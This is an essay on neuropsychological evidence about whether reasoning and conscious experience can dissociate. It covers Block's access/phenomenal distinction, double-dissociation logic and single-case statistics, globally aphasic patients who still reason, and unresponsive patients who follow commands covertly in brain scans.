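# Can reasoning ability and conscious experience be shown to come apart? Evidence from brain damage and the limits of inference

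## What a dissociation is and how patients are used to find one

Brain damage can take away one of a patient's mental abilities and leave others almost intact. People with prosopagnosia, for example, cannot recognise the faces of their closest relatives, though most still know their friends by voice. Neuropsychologists, who study the mind through such injuries, call this pattern a dissociation and treat it as evidence that the lost and spared abilities depend on at least partly different mechanisms.

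The same method bears on an older question about reasoning and experience. Could a person draw conclusions and solve problems without having any experiences, or see and feel pain without being able to reason? If so, could anyone else find out? Brain injuries are an obvious source of evidence, since researchers may not remove an ability from a healthy person to see what else is lost. But they developed the method for abilities they can score, such as memory and reading, and it is far from clear that experience can be scored.

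### Experience, access and report

In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, the philosopher Ned Block (1995) distinguished two things that people confuse because both are called "consciousness". One is experience, which he called phenomenal consciousness. A subject has it when there is something it is like for them to see, feel or think. Block admitted that he could not define it without circularity, and said that one can only offer near-synonyms and point to examples, such as tasting something or having a pain.

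The other is access. On Block's definition, a person has access to some content when it is poised for use as a premise in reasoning, for the rational control of action and for the rational control of speech, even if it is not being used at the moment. Meeting all three conditions is enough for access, but Block did not require the one about speech, because he wanted to allow that chimpanzees have access too. He considered speech the least important of the three, though often the best practical guide to whether someone has access.

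A report is any deliberate signal, in words, gestures or button presses, that a subject uses to communicate what he or she experiences. Experience, reasoning and report ordinarily occur together. For example, someone sees a bus, can work out from it that the timetable is wrong, and says "there's the bus".

Block's examples show how experience and access might separate. In one, a person deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been pounding outside for some time. On Block's reading, the person experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. His example of the opposite case, access without the matching experience, starts from blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of the visual field, yet guess correctly about some of what is there. He imagined a "superblindsight" patient who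 had learned to prompt himself, so that knowledge of a line in the blind area came to mind without any visual experience of it. Block knew of no real patient like this.

Imaginary cases establish only that the two concepts differ. Mangan (1997), in *Empirical status of Block's phenomenal/access distinction*, objected that two concepts may still pick out a single thing in the world, and Block replied that nobody yet knows whether they do. (Whether experience could be separated from its function even in principle is a further dispute.)

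Reasoning ability is a person's general capacity to draw conclusions and solve new problems, and tests such as matrix puzzles measure it. It differs from access, which concerns a particular piece of information at a particular time. A person with blindsight may reason well but still be unable to use a line that an experimenter has just flashed in their blind area in their reasoning.

Being conscious at all also differs from being conscious of something in particular. Someone under deep anaesthesia is not conscious at all, while someone with blindsight is awake, talking and full of experiences, and lacks only the experience of certain things in certain places. Block warned against equating this distinction with his own, with experience as the general condition and access as the consciousness *of* things, because seeing a square is itself an experience of a square. The difference limits what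 a patient can prove. People with blindsight have plenty of experiences, so however well they guess, they cannot show that reasoning goes on in a person with no experience at all.

### Single and double dissociations

*Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010), a philosophical study of how neuropsychologists draw their conclusions, describes two memory patients who illustrate the logic. Surgeons removed parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of the brain of one patient, known as HM. Afterwards he could not commit new events to long-term memory, but his short-term memory was fine: he could repeat six digits in order and five in reverse.

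At the time, most researchers thought that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. HM fitted this theory, since he could have kept short-term memory and lost something that only long-term memory needs. But the theory also implied that nobody could lose short-term memory and still form long-term memories. Then Elizabeth Warrington described KF, a man with damage to the left parietal lobe. When he heard two digits he could recall only the first, yet he learned new pairs of words at a normal rate. Her colleague Tim Shallice told her that this was "theoretically impossible". Researchers later replaced the theory with models that included a second route into long-term memory.

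HM's case alone is a single dissociation. Together with KF's, it forms a double dissociation, in which one patient loses A but keeps B and the other shows the reverse pattern.

A single dissociation is weak evidence for separate systems because one task may just be harder than the other. Shallice, quoted by Davies, gives the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. A single reading system running at reduced capacity would manage the easy words and fail on the difficult ones, so no one would conclude that the brain has separate systems for the two. That explanation would not work for a patient with the reverse pattern, who reads rare words but struggles with common ones.

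Two patients can each do better on a different task even when both tasks depend on the same system. Suppose that performance on the first task holds up under mild damage and then collapses, while performance on the second falls steadily as damage increases. With invented numbers, a mildly damaged patient might score 95 on the first task and 70 on the second, and a severely damaged one 5 and 20. This looks like a double dissociation, but the patients differ only in how badly the one system is damaged. To rule out such cases, Shallice also compared the patients with each other on each task. One patient must score higher than the other on one task and lower on the other task. HM and KF meet this requirement, but the invented patients do not, because the severely damaged one scores lower on both tasks.

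The history of HM and KF has a close parallel in theories of experience. Block discusses a model by the psychologist Daniel Schacter in which a system for experience stands between the specialised systems of perception and the executive system that controls reasoning. Experience is a gateway in this model, much as short-term memory was once thought to be. Patients who have experiences but cannot reason would fit the model, because damage beyond the gateway would leave it intact. A counterpart of KF, who reasons freely about things that he or she does not experience, would contradict it. Finding the second kind of patient would therefore matter more, at least to anyone who thinks that reasoning depends on experience.

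### What the inference assumes

Neuropsychologists need some assumptions to infer how normal minds work from damaged ones, and Davies lists three. The mind must consist of somewhat independent components, so that an injury can remove one and spare others. Damage must subtract from the system without adding parts or rearranging the old ones. And healthy people must share the same basic design, or a finding in one patient would apply only to that patient. Coltheart (2017), in *The assumptions of cognitive neuropsychology*, reviewed a closely related list and judged every item still defensible.

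The assumption about subtraction would be doubtful if stroke patients improved because healthy cortex took over the work of lost cortex. Their brains would then be organised differently, and we could learn little from what they can do about how the parts fitted together before. In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) argue that such takeovers do not happen. One of their examples comes from mice, in which each whisker has its own patch of sensory cortex. After a stroke destroyed one patch, researchers looked for neighbouring neurons that had switched to the affected whisker and found none. Some neighbouring cells had responded to that whisker all along, and these responded more strongly once the mouse had to rely on it.

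The hardest case for Makin and Krakauer is an experiment on newborn ferrets, in which researchers rerouted signals from the eye into the auditory pathway. The auditory cortex developed a map of visual orientations like the one in normal visual cortex, and when the researchers later destroyed that cortex, the animals largely lost the ability to detect light through the rerouted pathway. Makin and Krakauer answer that detecting a signal is a generic job that auditory cortex could do anyway. That is a fair reading of the behaviour, but the map is harder to explain this way. The subtraction assumption is more secure for an adult who has a stroke than for a brain that developed abnormally from the start, because that brain never had a normal system to subtract from.

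A patient may also pass a test in an unusual way. Davies points out that this does not violate the assumption, because a workaround can make new use of old parts. But a normal score does not necessarily mean that the normal process has survived.

Goldberg's *Rise and fall of modular orthodoxy* criticizes the assumption of a shared design and the habit of treating one striking patient as a guide to everyone. Neuropsychologists tend to explain a very rare pattern by saying that few injuries happen to hit exactly one component. But the pattern could also be rare because the patient's mind was unusual before the injury. This second explanation becomes more of a concern as cases get rarer, and several of the cases that bear on experience are very rare.

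Even if all the assumptions hold, a double dissociation does not prove that there are two systems. Shallice's counterexample, as Davies reports it, is a pair of patients with small blind patches in different places. One sees perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15 degrees, and the other has the reverse. This is a double dissociation, yet nobody thinks that vision at 9 degrees and vision at 15 degrees are separate faculties. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation cannot in general be relied on to reveal the structure of the mind. Davies argues that evidence never entails a theory in any science, and that a double dissociation can still favour one explanation over its rivals, as the case of KF did. Davies's position is the stronger one, provided that people who cite a double dissociation say which rival explanations they have considered.

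### Comparing one patient with a few controls

In practice, a researcher judges whether a patient is "impaired" or "spared" by comparing one score with those of perhaps a dozen healthy volunteers. A simple method is the z-test, which counts how many standard deviations (a measure of the typical spread of scores) the patient falls below the volunteers' average. With small groups, this test wrongly classifies too many people as impaired, because it treats the volunteers' average and standard deviation as the true values for the whole population, and a small sample tends to understate the real spread.

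Rittmo and McIntosh, in *The R package singcar*, a guide to software for such comparisons, set out the usual correction, which Crawford and Howell made popular in neuropsychology in 1998. It treats the patient as a sample of one:

t = (x − m) / (s × √((n + 1)/n)), with n − 1 degrees of freedom

Here x is the patient's score, and m, s and n are the mean, standard deviation and number of the controls. Suppose 12 controls average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the patient scores 30. The square root of 13/12 is about 1.04, so t is −20 divided by 10.4, or about −1.92. With 11 degrees of freedom, the two-tailed p-value is about 0.08. The plain z-test gives −2 and a p-value of about 0.046. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the patient just counts as impaired on the z-test but not on the t-test.

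Researchers often run the test one-tailed because they expect an injury to lower scores. This halves the p-value to about 0.04, which also means that about 4% of healthy people would score below this patient. It also brings the patient back under the threshold, so researchers should choose between one and two tails before seeing the data.

Real cases can be just as close. Rittmo and McIntosh work through data on DF, a much-studied woman whose brain damage left her with visual form agnosia, an inability to recognise shapes by sight. The data measure her susceptibility to the size-weight illusion, in which the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier. With visual cues she scored 0.03, against an average of 0.16 among 28 controls. The one-tailed p-value was 0.048, and the share of healthy people who would score lower plausibly lies between about 1% and 12%.

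The test is even weaker as evidence that an ability has survived. If a patient's expected score is two standard deviations below average, which is a serious deficit, Rittmo and McIntosh calculate that the one-tailed test with 16 controls detects it only about 58% of the time. Even unlimited controls would raise this only to about 64%, because a larger control group measures the variation among healthy people more precisely but does not reduce it. A non-significant difference therefore does not prove an ability intact, and a patient who "performed normally" in a case report may still have a substantial loss.

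Because a dissociation is a claim about the difference between two abilities, showing one also requires testing that difference. With a cut-off at two standard deviations below average, a patient who scores 2.1 below on one task and 1.9 below on the other would count as impaired on the first and normal on the second, despite being about equally bad at both. Crawford and Garthwaite (2005), in *Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations in single-case studies*, simulated patients with equal deficits on two tasks and found that the conventional criteria very often classified them as having a dissociation. Testing the difference between the two scores reduced these errors to an acceptable level. But this test can also fail when scores are extreme. Rittmo and McIntosh report that it found a false dissociation up to 35% of the time in simulated patients eight standard deviations below average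 on both tasks.

### Scoring experience

Finding a dissociation this way requires one score for reasoning and another for experience, and experience is harder to score. A matrix puzzle has a right answer, so the examiner can mark the patient's response the same way whether the patient says it, points to it or presses a button. Researchers have no such answer to check against when they ask whether a patient had an experience, so they rely on the patient's report or on an indirect measure, such as a pattern of brain activity.

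Reports of experience depend on abilities that brain damage can remove. The patient has to understand the question, remember the experience long enough to answer, and be willing to say yes on the evidence available. Signal detection theory is the standard way to separate that willingness from sensitivity. A patient who has lost the ability to reason may also lose the ability to report, and will then look like someone who has lost experience. Block declined to assume that "if you don't say it you haven't got it". Using another measure in place of reports does not entirely solve the problem, because researchers first have to check that measure against people who can report.

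With that warning, reasoning and experience allow four combinations, and researchers or philosophers have offered patients for each.

| | Experience present | Experience absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning present** | People with severe aphasia (loss of language) who still solve problems; outwardly unresponsive patients whose brain recordings show that they follow commands | People with normal test scores who report that their inner experience has gone; for part of the visual field only, people with blindsight |
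| **Reasoning absent or much reduced** | People with frontal-lobe damage or dementia; children born without most of the cortex | People in a coma; unresponsive patients who show no sign of either in behaviour or in brain recordings |

Split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main bundle of fibres between the two hemispheres, are hard to place in any one cell. In *An example of access-consciousness without phenomenal consciousness?*, the neurosurgeon Joseph Bogen (1997) noted that the right hemisphere can act rationally on information that the patient, speaking from the left hemisphere, denies having. Bogen believed that the right hemisphere has experiences of its own. He added that if he was wrong, it is a readily repeatable example of access without experience, which Block had been unable to find among patients.

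If both the top-right and the bottom-left cells are accepted, they might complete the double dissociation, but it would be an odd one because the two cells rely on different kinds of evidence about experience. HM and KF both repeated digits, so their short-term memories were scored on the same scale. In the top-right cell, the evidence that experience is missing is mostly the patient's own report. Many patients in the bottom-left cell cannot report their experience, so the evidence that it is present has to come from another source.

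## Severe aphasia: reasoning without language

Aphasia is the loss of language after brain damage, most often a stroke in the left hemisphere. People with Broca's aphasia understand most of what they hear but struggle to speak. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak easily, but much of what they say is garbled and their comprehension is poor. Global aphasia combines both problems, as Adams explains in *Global aphasia and the language of thought* (2020). Patients can produce and understand little or no language, spoken or written.

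Global aphasia removes the usual means of reporting experience. A patient who cannot understand the question "What do you see?" cannot answer it, whatever they see. Many philosophers and linguists have held that people think in their natural language, so anyone who lost it would also lose the ability to reason. If they were right, we could learn little from global aphasia about how reasoning relates to experience, because language, reasoning and report would all disappear together.

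### Tests that need few words

Researchers first have to establish how much language a patient has left. One standard test uses reversible sentences. The patient hears or reads "The man killed the lion" and chooses between a picture of that event and a picture of a lion killing a man. Both pictures contain a man, a lion and a killing, so the patient needs to understand the grammar to choose reliably. Someone who guesses will be right about half the time.

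Rosemary Varley, who studies acquired language disorders at University College London, has spent more than two decades testing people who fail this test. One of them is S.A., a retired police officer. In a 2000 study by Varley and Michael Siegal, which Adams describes in detail, S.A. looked at a picture of an event, such as a car that had crashed into a tree, and pointed to its likely cause. The choices were an alcoholic drink, a helicopter and an axe. The wrong answers were also connected to the scene in some way, so he could not succeed just by matching things that go together. After three practice trials, he worked through 15 items with no further instructions. On a related test, in which he arranged drawings to tell a story, he scored at the 84th percentile.

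Understanding that another person can have a false belief is harder to test without words. S.A. saw a pillbox that contained buttons, and had to indicate what a person who had not looked inside would think was in it. The researchers first taught him to use two cards in place of the questions. He guessed how many balls were in a bag while they showed him a card with a thought bubble and the word "think", then counted them next to a card with the word "really". S.A. made some mistakes but scored well above chance, and M.R., another patient with a severe loss of grammar, got five out of five. Apperly, Samson and colleagues (2006), in *Intact first- and second-order false belief reasoning in a patient*, found nearly perfect performance in P.H., whose losses included the kinds of embedded clause that developmental psychologists most closely link with children's understanding of belief.

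Arithmetic allows a closer comparison with language because it has a grammar of its own. In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) tested S.A. and two other men, S.O. and P.R. On reversible sentences, the three scored between 32 and 49 out of 100. They did much better on subtractions that can also be reversed, such as 59 − 13 and 13 − 59, scoring 40, 35 and 37 out of 40. Brackets can also nest inside each other, as clauses do. Ignoring the brackets in 36 ÷ (3 × 2) and working from left to right gives 24 instead of 6. The men solved 45, 52 and 43 of 64 problems with brackets, and only 7 of their 52 mistakes came from ignoring the brackets.

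The men do not seem to have calculated in number words. When S.O. labeled sets of counters, he wrote the correct numeral every time but the correct word only 14% of the time. It is less clear whether the men's arithmetic was fully normal, because Varley and colleagues did not test healthy people for comparison. S.O. had been a university professor with advanced mathematical training, yet he got only 13 of 20 multiplications and 11 of 20 divisions right. He had probably lost some of his arithmetic ability, though not the ability to handle structure.

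Fedorenko and Varley's review *Language and thought are not the same thing* (2016) adds that people with global aphasia can solve logic problems, appreciate music and find their way around. Varley described these findings more cautiously in a later lecture, *Language and thought* (2023), where she reported spared abilities in "some people with global aphasia".

### Two patients and forty rules

Logic was the largest gap in this work because it is the kind of thinking that looks most like language. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) filled much of that gap in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought*. They retested S.A., who was 78, 33 years after an infection led to extensive damage in his left hemisphere. They also tested G.S., a 50-year-old who had worked in cybersecurity until his stroke.

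Both men were at or near chance on most tests of grammar. *The Language of Thought is not Language* (Kean, Fung and colleagues, 2024), an earlier account of the same work, gives detailed scores that pure guessing would not produce. On written active sentences ("the man killed the lion"), G.S. got 32 of 40 right, but on passive ones ("the lion was killed by the man") he got only 6 of 40. S.A. scored 34 and 12. They probably assumed that the first noun names whoever performed the action, which works for active sentences and fails for passive ones. Both also kept a good deal of vocabulary. They could match most words to pictures, and G.S. could name 19 of 20 common objects, although S.A. could name only one.

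In the main test, the men saw a list of numbers turn into another list and had to work out the rule. One example is

[5 7] → [7 5 7]

Several rules fit this. One puts the last number in front of the list, and another puts the largest number there. A third writes the list backwards and then forwards, without repeating the number in the middle. For the next list, [8 6 3], these rules give [3 8 6 3], [8 8 6 3] and [3 6 8 6 3] respectively. The third answer is correct. A solver who had settled on one of the other rules would learn that it was wrong and have to find a new one that fitted both examples. Rules in other problems involved adding 2 to every number or removing repeats.

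The men worked on paper and wrote their answers in digits. They continued with each rule until they got four problems in a row right or ran out of problems. S.A. solved 19 of 25 rules and G.S. solved 39 of 40. Neither man's score differed significantly from those of 40 healthy people of similar age on Crawford and Howell's statistical test for comparing a single patient with a control group. On its own, this is weak evidence that their reasoning was normal, because the test often misses real deficits.

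Their scores on matrix puzzles are more convincing. In these puzzles, the solver picks the pattern that completes an array of geometric patterns. S.A. got 25 of 30 right and G.S. got 26, which put them 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages. If scores follow the usual bell curve, S.A. did better than about 99% of people his age. He may have done even better before his brain damage, but he was not seriously impaired at these puzzles.

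When there was time, the researchers invited the men to show which rule they had found. G.S. drew one diagram of the numbers changing places, for a rule that reversed the list, and another of each number followed by its position. These drawings are reports by any reasonable definition. G.S. had lost most of the grammar needed to state a rule in a sentence, but he could still communicate one deliberately.

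### Language areas in healthy people

Kean and colleagues also scanned 29 healthy adults with functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. They located each person's language network by comparing activity when the person read sentences and when they read strings of made-up words. Then they measured how the same areas responded when a reasoning task became harder. A different subset of at least 17 volunteers did each task.

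| Comparison | Change in the language network (% signal) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Reading sentences rather than made-up words | 1.55 | below 0.0001 |
| Working out a rule rather than applying a known one | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Hard rather than easy syllogisms | −0.04 | 0.71 |
| Hard rather than easy visual patterns | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The effect for working out rules is small but statistically significant, so Kean and colleagues' phrase "not engaged" is slightly too strong. In any case, activity in healthy people cannot establish that an area is necessary. For example, *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports that healthy people used their language areas when they judged pictures of events, but S.A. and P.R. could still judge whether such events were plausible.

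The syllogism results are harder to interpret. An easy problem has this form: if a shape is square, it is not red; this shape is square; so it is not red. In a hard one, the shape is red, and the conclusion is that it is not square. Since the wording is nearly the same, subtracting the brain's response to easy problems from its response to hard ones should isolate the extra effort of deduction. But the subtraction also removes anything the two have in common, and the language areas responded strongly to both. Kean and colleagues attribute this to reading, which has some support because ordinary sentences of similar length produced about the same response. Still, the language areas could be performing a step of deduction that is equally demanding in both kinds of problem.

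The claim that pure deduction survives aphasia is the least secure part of the study. Testing patients could have settled the question, but S.A. and G.S. could not take a test made of sentences, and matrix puzzles test deduction together with guessing at rules.

Rule induction and the matrix puzzles instead produced strong responses in the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas active during many kinds of difficult tasks. Damage to this network lowers people's ability to solve new problems. Harder syllogisms increased activity in other frontal and parietal areas, but not in this network. "Reasoning" may therefore refer to several abilities that injuries could remove separately.

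### Are S.A. and G.S. exceptions?

People with aphasia often reason badly. In *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015) report that people with aphasia scored poorly on Raven's Coloured Progressive Matrices, puzzles much like those that S.A. and G.S. solved so well. The review *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language* describes an earlier study by Baldo's group in which stroke patients with worse comprehension and naming also did worse on these puzzles and on a card-sorting test.

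Kean and colleagues reply that the language areas lie close to areas that support other kinds of thinking, so a larger stroke is more likely to damage both. Baldo and colleagues answer that their patients had more trouble with items that required them to relate several features than with items they could solve by completing a visual pattern, so the damage did not simply lower every score. But the relational items may just be harder, in which case a general loss would affect them most. Or the stroke may have damaged areas that specialise in relational reasoning. *Under pressure*, a study of long-term aphasia after stroke, acknowledges a further problem. Examiners normally give the instructions for a common matrix test aloud, so some patients may fail partly because they do not know what to do.

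If reasoning required intact grammar, nobody with S.A.'s losses could score as he did, even if language and reasoning scores correlate in a larger group. Language may still help people reason.

Verbal interference experiments raise a similar worry. Healthy people sometimes do worse at a nonverbal task while repeating words or syllables, which might mean that they normally talk themselves through it. Kean and colleagues object that doing any two things at once is difficult. A proper experiment also needs an equally hard nonverbal distraction for comparison, and many studies lack one. Repeating syllables also mostly occupies brain areas that control speech sounds, not those that handle grammar and meaning. Even a flawless interference experiment would show only that healthy people use language for a task, and S.A.'s performance could still show that the task doesn't require it.

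Two patients are a small sample, but people with such severe losses are rare, and milder cases would prove less because the patients might be reasoning with the language they had left. Adams compares the search to looking for a white raven, since one is enough to refute the claim that all ravens are black. Likewise, one patient would be enough to show that reasoning doesn't require language, provided that patient really reasoned without it. Adams worries that these patients might not have, since they eventually understood what the researchers wanted and may have represented the task to themselves in language. Varley told him that it had sometimes taken gestures and drawings to make them understand.

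The remaining vocabulary makes this a serious objection. G.S. in particular could have named numbers and objects to himself. However, philosophers who think we reason in language usually appeal to the way grammar combines words into complex thoughts, and both men had largely lost grammar. It is hard to see how someone who cannot use grammar to work out who killed whom in a sentence could use it to work out that a list runs backwards and then forwards. Inner words might still have helped them keep track of individual items.

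Both men also learned language as children and used it for decades before their injuries, so language may have helped to build abilities that no longer need it. Varley and colleagues accepted this possibility for arithmetic in 2005. Research on infants has not settled whether reasoning needs language to develop. Kean and colleagues cite evidence that babies can reason about "either this or that" before they can talk, but also evidence that children of two and a half fail simple tests of the same inference. This uncertainty limits what aphasia can tell us about how people come to reason, but it matters less for whether an adult who has lost language can still reason.

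Fedorenko and her colleagues go further and argue that language is mainly a tool for communication, a view that Noam Chomsky and others reject (The New York Times, 2024). Evidence from these patients cannot settle the dispute, because an ability may survive the loss of something that was once important to it.

### What it is like to lose language

These experiments show that S.A. and G.S. had access in Block's sense, which does not require speech, because they could use what they saw to reason and to control what they wrote. The experiments did not measure experience. Nobody involved has suggested that the men lack it, but their aphasia prevented anyone from simply asking them about it.

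One option is to teach such patients another kind of language. In 1973 Glass, Gazzaniga and Premack, whose work Adams summarises, taught people with global aphasia to arrange paper symbols into short sentences. The patients took about a month on average to learn the first step, marking two objects as the same or different. Several later learned to negate a sentence, and some could write the equivalent of "Andrea stir water". They recovered an impressive ability to communicate, but had nowhere near the vocabulary needed to describe experience.

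Another option is to wait until language returns. Lecours and Joanette (1980), in *Linguistic and other Psychological Aspects of Paroxysmal Aphasia*, describe a man who repeatedly lost and regained language. "Brother John" was a 50-year-old member of a religious order who answered readers' letters for its magazine. He had epilepsy, and 12 to 15 times a year a seizure disrupted his language for one to eleven hours. He remained conscious throughout if he fought off an initial sleepiness. At the worst point, he could not tell his native French from a foreign language.

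His inner speech failed along with his outer speech. During one spell he saw a picture of a television and pointed to the set in the room. He later said he had known what it was but could not tell the researchers the word, "since I could not tell it to myself".

One severe spell came as he arrived by train in a small Swiss town he had never visited. He collected his suitcases, presented his ticket and found a hotel, though he could barely read, if at all. The clerk waved him away, so he found another hotel, where he showed the receptionist his medical bracelet and opened his passport at the page she needed. Later he went down to the restaurant and pointed to a line on the menu where he expected the main courses to be. It was fish, which he disliked. He ate the vegetables, went back to his room and slept until he could speak again. Then he went to find the receptionist and explain.

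Lecours and Joanette took this as good evidence that he could think without language. They were less sure that he could have sat with his eyes closed and reflected on Thomas Aquinas. Discovering the rules, as S.A. and G.S. did, is a much more abstract task than finding a hotel, but the two men had the numbers in front of them on paper. It is still unknown whether anyone can follow a long abstract argument without words or other symbols.

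Brother John also described what he experienced during the spells, when he had almost no language. He said he heard people talking and knew that it meant something, "but I do not understand". He felt increasingly dejected and sometimes wept at being cut off from others.

They are also memories, and he put them into words only after his language had returned, so he might have filled gaps without noticing. Lecours and Joanette could check some of what he said, because they had often examined him during spells over five years, and his recollections of events were often precise. During some spells he recorded his own speech on tape, as they had told him to days or weeks earlier. But he was not a perfect witness, and was surprised when they told him that he used to repeat the same made-up word in spell after spell. They had no routine tests of gesture or object recognition from the peak of a spell,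 when his language was at its worst, and they were not with him in Switzerland.

No such check can directly test whether Brother John felt anything during his spells. He might have felt nothing while his brain stored an accurate record of events, which he later remembered as if he had experienced them. But the same could be said of anyone's memory of yesterday. His aphasia gives no special reason to believe it, and his tears during the spells are some reason to doubt it.

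The neuroanatomist Jill Bolte Taylor is a better-known but less useful case. A blood vessel burst in the left side of her brain, and Morin (2009), in *Self-awareness deficits following loss of inner speech*, argued from her later account that losing her inner speech had caused a broad loss of self-awareness. A commentary, *Self-awareness without inner speech* (2009), replied that her losses were piecemeal and that some of the self-awareness she described did not depend on inner speech. Her stroke also affected much more than language. According to the introduction to her 2008 talk, *Stroke of Insight*, she "remembered every moment", but the description reposted by IASP, an association of pain researchers, lists memory among the functions that shut down. If that description is right, her account must be partly a reconstruction.

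Even on Morin's reading, what Taylor lost was self-awareness, the ability to think about herself as herself. Someone could lose that ability and still see colours or feel pain. The same distinction applies to a woman with aphasia in Nautilus' *What Happens When You Can't Talk to Yourself*, who describes her inner silence as a total loss of identity. She still experienced that loss and can say what it was like.

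In a conference poster, Morin cites a finding that conscious experience and inner speech return together as patients recover from cortical damage. This finding would be important if researchers could detect experience before inner speech returned. If they relied on patients' reports, the two would appear to return together even if experience had been there all along. A doctor who tests for awareness with spoken commands can similarly miss it in an unresponsive patient who has aphasia.

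Aphasia therefore separates language from reasoning, and verbal report from both reasoning and experience, but it does not separate reasoning from experience. S.A. and G.S. can reason and give every sign of having experiences. Brother John could reason at least well enough to find a bed for the night, and he remembered feeling miserable as he did so.

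## Unresponsive patients: following commands without moving

S.A. and G.S. had lost most of their grammar, but they could still write answers. Other people with severe brain injuries do not speak, point or squeeze a hand when a doctor asks them to, and doctors long took this to mean that they were not conscious. Brain recordings have since shown that some of them understand the request and carry it out in their imagination.

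### Coma, the vegetative state and the minimally conscious state

Doctors classify these patients by arousal (roughly, being awake) and awareness. Hawkins (2026) sets out the main categories in *Can she hear me?* A person in a coma shows neither arousal nor awareness. Patients in the vegetative state open their eyes, yawn, and sleep and wake in cycles, but show no awareness of their surroundings. They may also grimace or cry, which many doctors regard as reflexes. Many now prefer the name "unresponsive wakefulness syndrome" because "vegetative" sounds insulting.

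A patient in a minimally conscious state gives slight but reproducible signs of awareness. Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024) divided this state in two in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, the largest study of covert command following. Patients in the "plus" group follow commands, say something intelligible, or both. Patients in the "minus" group do neither, but they may, for example, follow a moving object with their eyes. Patients are considered to have emerged from the minimally conscious state once they use everyday objects properly or correctly answer simple yes-or-no questions about their situation.

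Clinicians usually assign these labels with the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, which Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020) describe in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*. Its 23 items cover hearing, vision, movement, the mouth and speech, communication, and arousal. The examiner presents each stimulus in a fixed way and scores the response. Within each of these six groups, the items range from a reflex at the bottom to a response that requires thought at the top. Patients vary widely from hour to hour, so Sinitsyn and colleagues examined each one five times over two or three days and kept the best result.

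Without a sensitive scale, doctors may misdiagnose nearly 40% of these patients (Schnakers, Overbeek and colleagues, 2025, *Consensus on covert awareness*). But even a perfect examiner can score only what the patient does. People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralysed, and doctors can recognise them because they can still answer by moving their eyes. If they lost those movements too, they would score as vegetative.

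### Playing tennis in a scanner

In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues described a young woman whom doctors had diagnosed as vegetative. They put her in a functional MRI scanner and asked her to imagine playing tennis for 30 seconds, until a cue told her to rest. At other times they asked her to imagine walking through the rooms of her house.

The two tasks normally activate different parts of the brain. Imagining tennis activates the supplementary motor area, which helps to plan coordinated movements. Imagining a walk through a house activates areas used in navigation, including the parahippocampal place area, on the underside of the brain. The woman's brain showed the appropriate pattern each time. *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"* (Owen, Coleman and colleagues, 2007) reports that her activity was statistically indistinguishable from that of 12 healthy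 volunteers.

Researchers use the term "cognitive motor dissociation" when a patient does not respond to commands at the bedside but recordings show the brain following them. Some researchers now test for it with electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp and needs no scanner. For instance, they ask patients to imagine opening and closing a hand, then compare the signal with periods of rest. Most of the 75 experts who completed a survey by Schnakers and colleagues preferred the name "covert awareness". That name implies that the patient is aware, while "cognitive motor dissociation" describes only the mismatch between behaviour and brain activity.

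In 2010 Martin Monti and colleagues tried the tennis and house tasks with 54 patients. Schnakers and colleagues report that five succeeded, two diagnosed as vegetative and three as minimally conscious. Hawkins notes that when doctors examined one of the vegetative patients more rigorously at the bedside, they also found signs of minimal consciousness. One of the five then answered yes-or-no questions about his own life, using one kind of imagery for yes and the other for no. His answers were reports, just as nods would have been, and the researchers chose questions whose answers his family could check.

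### A reasoning test without movement

Remembering a fact about one's life takes comprehension and memory, but little reasoning. In *Assessing residual reasoning ability in overtly non-communicative patients using fMRI*, Hampshire, Parkin and colleagues (2012) adapted a verbal puzzle on which performance is known to correlate with IQ. The participant hears a sentence about the order of a face and a house, works out which is in front, and imagines it. If "the face precedes the house", the answer is the face. If "the face is not followed by the house", the answer is the house. The sentences had four levels of difficulty, with negatives and passives making them harder. Participants had ten seconds to solve each one and imagine the answer, then ten seconds of rest.

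On some trials, the researchers simply told participants which object to imagine. This showed which brain areas each kind of imagery activated in each person, so the researchers could check the same areas for answers to the puzzles. In 20 healthy volunteers, the areas for imagining a house became more active when "house" was the correct answer. An area in the right frontal lobe was active early in each trial, and more so for harder sentences.

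The patient was a 45-year-old man with extensive damage to his frontal and temporal lobes from a car accident two and a half years earlier. Doctors examined him on 11 days and would have diagnosed him as vegetative on nine of them. On the other two, he made slight movements that were hard to elicit again. Other brain recordings had shown that he responded to sound, but not that he understood speech. On the day of the reasoning test, though, he followed simple instructions to imagine things.

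He also appeared to solve the puzzles. Activity in the areas he used to imagine a house was higher when "house" was the correct answer, and a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. The difference appeared at every level of difficulty except the hardest, where about one in seven healthy young people in a pilot study also did no better than chance. He was probably still trying at that level, because the surviving part of his right frontal lobe was most active during the hardest sentences.

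The results for single levels are less certain. Each run of the task had only 16 puzzles, four at each level, and the differences at the second and third levels were too small to remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing four levels. The combined result is good evidence that he could reason from some of the sentences, but not that he could do so reliably at all three easier levels.

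Hampshire and colleagues selected this patient because he could follow imagery instructions, so his success does not indicate how many unresponsive patients can reason. It does show that a man who looked vegetative on most days could understand a sentence, transform it in his head and signal the result, which means that, in Block's terms, he had access to what he heard.

### How common is it?

Bodien and colleagues combined results from 353 adults tested at six centres in North America and Europe between 2006 and 2023. Of the 241 who showed no visible response to commands, 60 (25%) responded on functional MRI or EEG.

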